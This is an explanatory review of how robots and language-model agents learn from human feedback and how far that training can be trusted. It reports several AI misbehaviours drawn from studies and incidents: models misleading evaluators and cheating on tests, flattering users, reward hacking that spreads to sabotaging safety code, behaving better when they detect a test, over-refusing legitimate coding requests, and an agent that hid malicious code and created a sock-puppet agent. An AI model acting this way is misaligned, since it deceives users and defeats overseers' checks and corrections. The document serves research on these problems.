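Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. That may be partly right, but the demonstration itself could also have misled people. If an update helps on the feedback board but does harm elsewhere, someone who sees only the feedback board has good reason to accept it. People who teach robots may often be in this position, because a natural way to check a correction is to have the robot repeat the movement it just got wrong.

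Although the same-board demonstrations were less useful, people who saw them agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 on a seven-point scale). A developer who chose between the two methods based on user satisfaction could easily pick the one that hides harmful updates.

At the end, participants could play one more round themselves or let the agent play, and their bonus depended on the score. Unlike a questionnaire, this choice measures reliance with money at stake. People who had seen contrast boards let the agent play most often, although the difference was clearly significant only compared with the random-board group. More importantly, in the contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference, so their decisions to rely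 on the agent had little to do with how good it was.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that teachers can learn to trust an agent appropriately, but the improvement came from how the program displayed the update. The method may also be hard to use outside a game, because the program needs a formula for the correct score to find the board where the two policies' scores differ most. Developers often use human feedback because they don't have such a formula. A household robot could instead look for situations in which its old and new policies behave differently and ask its owner which is better, but this would take more of the owner's time.

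## Language-model agents trained on human feedback

Language models are the most widely used systems that developers train on human judgments. Many now work as agents. They use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, then read the results and choose the next step. Their training method builds on the preference feedback that Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried on simpler agents in 2017. It has made language models much more useful, but it has also produced some of the clearest evidence that a system can win more approval from people without becoming more reliable.

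### From comparisons to a trained model

A new language model has only learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, as a list on a web page would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors supplied most of the human judgments, and the training had three steps:

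1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is behaviour cloning, with about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody labelled anything in this step.

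Ranking uses a contractor's time efficiently. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them gives up to 4.6 bits of information, while choosing between two answers gives at most one. Even so, if each ranking took five minutes, 33,000 rankings would take 2,750 hours, or about 70 hours per contractor.

In the third step, the reward for giving answer y to prompt x is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

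R(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, π₀ is the answer's probability after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as probable, the penalty is 0.46 points. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers that contractors ranked. This matters because a reward model's scores are less reliable for unfamiliar answers, as Tien and colleagues found with simulated agents.

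### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3 when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A small amount of human data had helped users more than making the model over 100 times larger.

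Results on safety tests were more mixed. In tasks that relied on a given text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. It also got worse at some standard language tasks, such as translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step.

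GPT-3 was trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so these differences don't show what each contributed. The version trained only on demonstrations is a better baseline. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that version 73% of the time, so training on comparisons improved the answers beyond what demonstrations had achieved.

Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. However, Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. The main test also used the same kind of judgment as the training, so if contractors overlooked a certain kind of error during training, they would probably overlook it in the test too.

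### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the three-step procedure. The researchers trained small language models on tasks with known answers and compared how often the models were right, and how often people believed them, before and after the reinforcement learning.

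In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

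Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs, so as a substitute they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests of their own.

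| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments by people, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

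The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the first reward model, people judged the answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier versions had sometimes switched sides halfway through. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

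In the most informative experiment, a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore a reward that measured whether an answer looked right, not reinforcement learning itself. It arose with an automatic check as well as with human judgments.

The evaluators had only a few minutes and would presumably have caught more errors with more time. But the time limit is realistic for much of the feedback developers collect, and checking an agent's work can take far longer than checking one answer.

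More recent models can still mislead someone who reads their work quickly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a few days of tests on what was then Anthropic's newest model. A grading program had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice suspected that the grader was faulty, but a closer look showed that numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code. This is one tester's experience, and it doesn't show whether human feedback caused the false explanations.

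### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on users' approval. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began replacing it with the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

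According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update that the post examines added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy [excessive agreement or flattery] in check".

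Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the users' signal has 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

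OpenAI's checks failed for a similar reason. The company had used approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. Results on the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction, which it later called "the wrong call".

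OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if users like the model. Its account is good evidence of how a developer can misread approval, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update included several changes and OpenAI did not report results from training the model without that signal.

### Do people trust flattering models more?

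Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects the person who receives it. They first compared how 11 language models and people answered requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

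In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a language model for eight rounds. About half talked to a model that took their side, and the rest talked to one that disapproved of what they had done.

| Rating after the conversation | Flattering model compared with the disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Trust in the model's competence and reliability | 8% higher |
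| Trust in its honesty and morals | 9% higher |
| Quality of its answers | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that one had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |

The other two experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used imagined conflicts and found effects in the same direction. All of these conflicts came from posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, so participants put more trust in the adviser that contradicted its verdict. Telling participants that the answer came from an AI system lowered their trust somewhat but did not make the flattery less persuasive.

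It is less clear that flattery raises trust above a normal level. For the live conversations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral model for comparison, because people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of being scolded.

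People's trust in taught robots mostly depended on how well the robots performed, but people cannot see within eight rounds of chat whether advice about a quarrel works. Many participants described the flattering model as objective or fair. Trust based on such impressions is poorly calibrated, and a high trust score for an advice model may mean only that the model agrees with its users.

The participants did not train the models, but their ratings show what training on such ratings would reward. If people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the alternative. Even this small difference will keep pushing the model towards flattery during reinforcement learning unless something else in the reward outweighs it. Cheng and colleagues think training for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already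 made models more sycophantic.

### Whether safe conversation leads to safe action

A language model can refuse a harmful request in words and carry it out anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) describes a test of five models with 2,304 prompts, some of which called for an answer and some for a tool call, which is a command to outside software. In that test, how often a model refused in conversation did not reliably predict how safely it used tools. In some cases, the mismatch between words and actions reached 66% of the requests that the model had refused in conversation.

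The researchers also found that in four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so a weak refusal signal can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how training can produce such a split. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. It then began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers'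 aims and trying to sabotage code for safety research.

MacDiarmid and colleagues next applied ordinary safety training from human feedback, using prompts that resembled conversations. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only by talking to it would have concluded that the training had worked.

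Three remedies were effective:

- **Preventing the cheating.** If the model could not get a reward by cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not develop.
- **Varying the safety training.** Human-feedback training worked better when its prompts covered a wider range of situations than conversation.
- **Permitting the cheating.** When the instructions during training said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers call this inoculation prompting.

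The second remedy suggests that human feedback failed because it covered the wrong situations, a form of covariate shift. The third needs no extra feedback. A plausible explanation for why it works is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The researchers had given the model knowledge of the cheats in advance, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often.

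Training on written refusals carries over to actions in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6 percentage points in one model, 54.8 in another and 61.5 in a third. Other models showed no clear result, and the study did not repeat any training run. In the wider study, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came in the same turn as a written refusal.

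Training agents to act safely can have a lasting effect. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied harm that an agent causes while doing an ordinary task, without any harmful request. The four models in the study had already been through their developers' safety training, but further training on agent tasks made them much safer. After a later round of training for helpfulness, 84% of that gain in safety remained. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites the study as support for the view that safety in conversation does not fully carry over to agents. The study also supports the view that safety training can work when it covers what agents do.

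Safety scores for agents are meaningful only alongside scores for usefulness, as with the simulated car that rarely crashed because it had learned to stay still. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) mentions a filter against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The filter cut the attacks' success rate from 58% to 8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack also fell, from 69% to 41%. This filter works on a finished model, but training can involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

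### People, AI models and automatic checks as judges

Developers can use another language model, instead of contractors, to compare answers. Anthropic researchers introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a language model decides which of two answers fits them better. Developers train the reward model on these choices instead of human ones. The original version used AI judgments to teach the model to avoid harm, but still used human comparisons to teach it to be helpful.

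Using an AI judge saves a great deal of human time but still depends on human judgment, since people choose the principles and the judge has learned from people. It may also have inherited their weaknesses. The 11 models in the study of flattery sided too readily with the people who wrote to them, and a judge with that tendency might reward it in other models.

The third option is an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Such a check is cheap to run and isn't swayed by flattery, but it works only for tasks with checkable results and catches only the errors it tests for. Wen and colleagues' model, trained with two easy tests per task, learned to write programs that merely looked correct, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat on automatic checks. In both studies, how easily the model could pass without doing the task mattered more than whether a human or a program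 judged it.

Current models learn from a mixture of all three, in proportions that developers do not publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that after the model learned to predict text, further training aimed to fit it to a "constitution", a document describing the values it should have. It adds that paid workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for reinforcement learning but does not state how much of it came from people. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models first learn from ideal answers "written by humans or existing models".

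Human judgments are therefore still part of the training, but nobody outside these companies can tell how large a part, so it is hard to know which improvements come from human feedback. Opus 5 did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's tests of agent safety, with the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection. The two models may differ in their initial training, human preference data, AI judgments and automatic checks, among other things, and any of these could have caused the improvement.

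InstructGPT remains a clearer case because OpenAI compared versions that had gone through different training steps. Human demonstrations and comparisons made the model more helpful and, on several tests, more truthful. Developers could make a similar comparison for a modern agent by training copies of one model with human judgments, with AI judgments and with neither, using the same tasks and the same amount of reinforcement learning. They would have to measure the copies' actions as well as their answers. Without that experiment, developers can attribute a 2026 agent's safety to their whole training process, but not to human feedback in particular.

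### Models that learn to game the grading

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, warned about its limits at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix. They argue that training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people, and that more capable models are learning to get the score in other ways. Christiano told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

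He gave an example from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent with a difficult assignment posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. The case fits the argument because the agent deceived people to complete its task, but it doesn't show which part of the agent's training was responsible.

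Developers are working on graders that are harder to fool. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He was concerned about the same problem as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, that a judge who can't check an answer can only reward one that looks right.

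The laboratories' own results show improvement on many of these points. Anthropic found much less sycophancy and fewer made-up facts in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor. It described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At that rate, agents producing a million outputs a day could still make up to 100 such attempts daily.

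Progress has been uneven. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 took too much initiative when operating a computer. It also found that Opus 5 often stated answers confidently when it was unsure, and made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor. In September, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour from very low to low, after it had disclosed several incidents.

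Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much the company's confidence in its models' alignment depends on testing. Based on the training process alone, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its models have pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. After also considering its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests, it judges severe cases "very unlikely".

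Those tests are hard to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an automated review of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

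One outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it look better. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The older model cheated more on that task, but its test results were a better guide to how it would behave when the prompt didn't mention a test.

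## What the studies measure and what they leave out

Researchers have mostly tested the claims about data efficiency, safety and trust separately and on different systems. Engineers who taught robot arms through live corrections rarely asked the operators whether they trusted the arms. Many of the people who were asked about trust had corrected systems that never learned from the corrections.

### Twenty studies with real participants

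Coroiu and colleagues, who ran the virtual-reality experiment on the timing of feedback, also reviewed research on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 journal articles and conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 and kept 20. In all 20 studies, real people gave feedback that trained a robot, and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people.

These are the numbers of studies that the review cites for each measure:

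| What the researchers measured | Studies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How much feedback people gave | 8 |
| How efficiently the robot learned | 7 |
| How well the robot did its task | 7 |
| Mental workload | 5 |
| Satisfaction | 5 |
| Robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions | 4 |
| Trust | 1 |
| Perceived safety | 1 |

Three studies measured both learning efficiency and safety-related actions. Only one study measured trust, and it is not listed as measuring either of the other two, so no study covered all three. The review mentions only one study that recorded how long people spent on each request for feedback.

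Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, five were larger, and the review puts the other five in neither group. Coroiu and colleagues note that the participants in the larger studies did not represent the robots' intended users. At least four of those five studies used computer simulations. It is easier to show a simulation to many people than to bring them to a robot, but people watching a robot on a screen are not at risk of being hit by it.

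The figure of one study in 20 doesn't show how often researchers measure trust. The search covered only one database, Scopus, and a paper had to contain a word for robots, a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user preference", and a term such as "reinforcement learning". The search had no terms for teaching, demonstrations or takeovers, and Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work that uses other terms.

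The inclusion rules could bias the figure in either direction. They excluded studies that measured only the robot, so robot-learning research as a whole may measure trust even more rarely. But they also excluded studies in which the feedback didn't train the robot, which would rule out an experiment like Chi and Malle's, where the researchers controlled the robot's progress. The review may therefore have missed some of the best-controlled evidence on trust.

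### What five robot papers report

Papers on live correction of robot arms leave out much of the information needed to test their claims. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, taught an arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. Whenever the operator takes over, their program records a preference for the operator's action over the one the arm had proposed. It gives this preference more weight where the learner still estimates that the operator's action is better. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes a related method, PACT, which gives the arm's poor movements before a takeover less credit for the eventual success.

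The table compares these two papers with three earlier ones.

| System | Number of trainers | Authors or trained operators? | Same learner run without human help? | Human time reported? | Harms counted? | Trust measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, on three tasks | Part of the preparation only | No | No |
| E2HiL (Deng and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | No | No |
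| *UniIntervene* | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | No | No |
| PACT | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | No | No |
| OHP-RL (Mo and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | No | No |

This count covers only five papers, not the whole field. The four newer ones all compare their methods with HIL-SERL, and three of them share a corresponding author, Ziwei Wang of Nanyang Technological University. Other papers outside this group do better on some points. Liu et al., for example, ran a similar learner with and without an operator.

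The missing information about trainers matters because HIL-SERL's results vary so much. It succeeded in every test in its own paper, but its average success was between 50% and about 80% in the other four papers, which used it as the comparison method. The tasks, robots and training times differed, and the operators' skill may have differed too. The HIL-SERL paper credits three of its four authors with performing experiments, so the people who trained the arms probably knew the system very well.

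How operators intervene can also change the result. Mo and colleagues usually had the operator bring the arm back to a point near the desired path. In a second version of the sandbag task, operators only moved the arm away from danger. Success after training fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with an earlier method that partly imitates the corrections. If each figure came from about 50 attempts, chance could explain the first drop but not the second. A paper that doesn't describe how operators intervened therefore omits a factor that can halve the success rate.

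The PACT paper reports the training time for each task and the share of steps the operator controlled, which is enough for a rough estimate of human time. If an operator watched every run from start to finish, HIL-SERL needed about 403 minutes of attention over the five tasks and PACT needed 315, or 22% less. Operators spent about 201 of those minutes steering with HIL-SERL and 118 with PACT, or 41% less. Counting only steering time therefore makes the saving look almost twice as large.

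### What ten successes in ten trials can show

Luo and colleagues tested most of their policies 100 times, but they tested the whole IKEA assembly only ten times because the task is long. The robot ran three trained policies in sequence, with up to two attempts at each, and completed the shelf every time.

If the robot's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is p¹⁰. That is 35% for a robot that succeeds nine times in ten and 11% for one that succeeds eight times in ten, so neither rate would be surprising. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes a rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. The lower bound is therefore the value of p for which

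p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

A robot that succeeds in all ten trials could still fail almost one time in three. Twenty successes in 20 trials would raise the lower bound on its success rate to 83%, and 50 in 50 would raise it to 93%.

Ten trials can still be enough to compare two methods. The policy that copied human data completed the shelf in one of ten attempts, and the confidence interval for its success rate goes up to only about 45%. HIL-SERL was clearly better at this task, although its exact reliability is uncertain.

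More test trials can't make up for having few trainers, because all the trials of a policy depend on the person who trained it. The same formula applies if each trainer counts as one trial. If a study has one operator, who trains the robot successfully, the lower bound on the share of similar operators who could do so is 2.5%. With three successful operators out of three it is 29%, and with ten out of ten it is 69%. These bounds assume that the researchers picked the operators at random from the people who would use the robot, which is unlikely if the researchers trained it themselves.

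Repeated training runs also matter, because a learner can get lucky early on and find a good strategy that it would usually miss. *UniIntervene* bases its intervention rates on three training runs. The main texts of the other four papers don't give the number of training runs per policy. HIL-SERL succeeded on 12 different tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain its results as a whole, but a single good run could easily account for a difference between two methods on one task.

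Some papers also omit the number of test trials. PACT's success rate on its hardest task was 62.5%, which could mean five successes in eight attempts or 125 in 200. The confidence interval would be about 24% to 91% with eight attempts and 55% to 69% with 200.

### Where the claims go beyond the measurements

The main results in the five abstracts are mostly measurements of success rates, training speed and the number of interventions. Safety usually appears as a reason for the work. Mo and colleagues, for example, begin their abstract with the problem of "inefficient and unsafe exploration" and present human intervention as a practical solution. A reader could easily conclude that they had shown training to be safer.

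Their evidence on safety comes mainly from the bell task, where the arm must come down from above to avoid tipping the bell over. The policy trained with the operator's preferences approached from above, while the one trained without them often moved sideways near the bell. This is a useful illustration, but it doesn't show how often either policy hit the bell from the side during training. Counting the times the bell fell over would have been a simple measure of harm. The success rates can't replace that count because they were nearly the same, at 100% for OHP-RL and 98% for HIL-SERL.

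*UniIntervene* concludes that the main burden of training with human help is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. But the paper doesn't count catastrophic failures or tally the reasons for takeovers, so its results don't show which is the greater burden. The conclusion may well be right, and it fits the pattern of takeovers in *Q-OIL*.

Luo and colleagues give some direct evidence that their training did little damage. The computer started up after the robot had assembled it, which they take as a sign that training hadn't harmed its delicate parts. However, the operator may not be the only reason. On tasks that involve contact, a controller pulls the arm towards its target position like a spring, and the program limits how far that spring can stretch. This caps the force on the parts even when the arm moves at random. Without a comparison that removes the operator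 but keeps the controller, nobody can tell how much each protected the parts.

Claims about effort can also mislead. The HIL-SERL abstract gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took six. Luo and colleagues describe the training as "largely autonomous", but a person supervises the robot throughout. The phrase better describes the share of steps the robot controls late in training than the amount of the operator's time that training takes.

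None of the five abstracts mentions trust. The claim about trust appears mainly in surveys such as the one by Baraka and colleagues, who present it as a possibility. The broadest claims about safety also come from surveys. Coroiu and colleagues call learning from human feedback "a promising approach for developing safe AI-based robots", although only four of the 20 studies they reviewed recorded robot actions that affect safety. They acknowledge this gap and conclude that researchers concentrate more on developing the AI than on the safety of the whole system.

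### A study that would test all three claims

A single experiment could test all three claims if the task were quick to learn and damage were cheap to repair. Plug insertion would be suitable, because HIL-SERL learned it in eight minutes in tests by Liu et al. Researchers could use sockets that break at a known force and cost little to replace. Every robot would start with the same learning program, reward and 20 demonstrations, with the demonstrations recorded by someone outside the study.

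| Who corrects the robot | Force limit | Training runs | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Yes | 64 | 64 teachers, and 64 people who each watch one teacher's robot |
| A program with fixed rules | Yes | 64 | 64 people who each watch one robot |
| Nobody | Yes | 20 | None |
| Nobody | No | 20 | None |

The teachers should be people from outside the research team who might use such a robot at work. After a short practice session, each would train one robot for 30 minutes. The person paired with each teacher would watch the same robot by video from another room, with every takeover marked on the screen. Both would see the same successes and failures, and the researchers wouldn't need to fake the robot's progress.

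To measure data efficiency, the researchers would save a copy of each policy every five minutes and later test the copies to find the first that succeeded nine times in ten. They could then report how many attempts, how much elapsed time and how much human time it had taken to reach that point. Human time should include instructing the robot, watching it and resetting the task, and the hours engineers spent writing the automatic program's rules. The robots that learn alone should have up to four hours each, so that the researchers can see how much slower they are.

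The researchers would measure harm during training by counting broken sockets and bent pins, per run and per thousand steps. Comparing the two groups of robots that learn alone would show what the force limit prevents by itself. Comparing the robots that have a teacher with those that have only the limit would show what a person adds. The researchers would then test every final policy on the same 50 sockets, including some at awkward angles, without the teacher, the rules or the force limit. People who don't know how each robot was trained should inspect the sockets.

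Before these tests, participants would answer questionnaires on trust and perceived safety and predict how many of the next 20 attempts would succeed. They would then decide, for each attempt, whether to pay to have it checked. If a check costs 10 cents and an unnoticed failure costs one euro, checking saves money only when the chance of failure is above 10%. The researchers could use these decisions to judge whether each person relied on the robot too much or too little. Stopping the training after a fixed time would help because the robots would differ in quality, giving participants real differences to notice.

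With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of half a standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the difference Honeycutt and colleagues found in 2020. It would be much less able to detect rare harm. The teachers' robots would make 3,200 test attempts in total, and even if none of them broke a socket, the true rate of breakage could still be about one in 870. At that rate, a household robot that did a hundred jobs a day would break something about every nine days.
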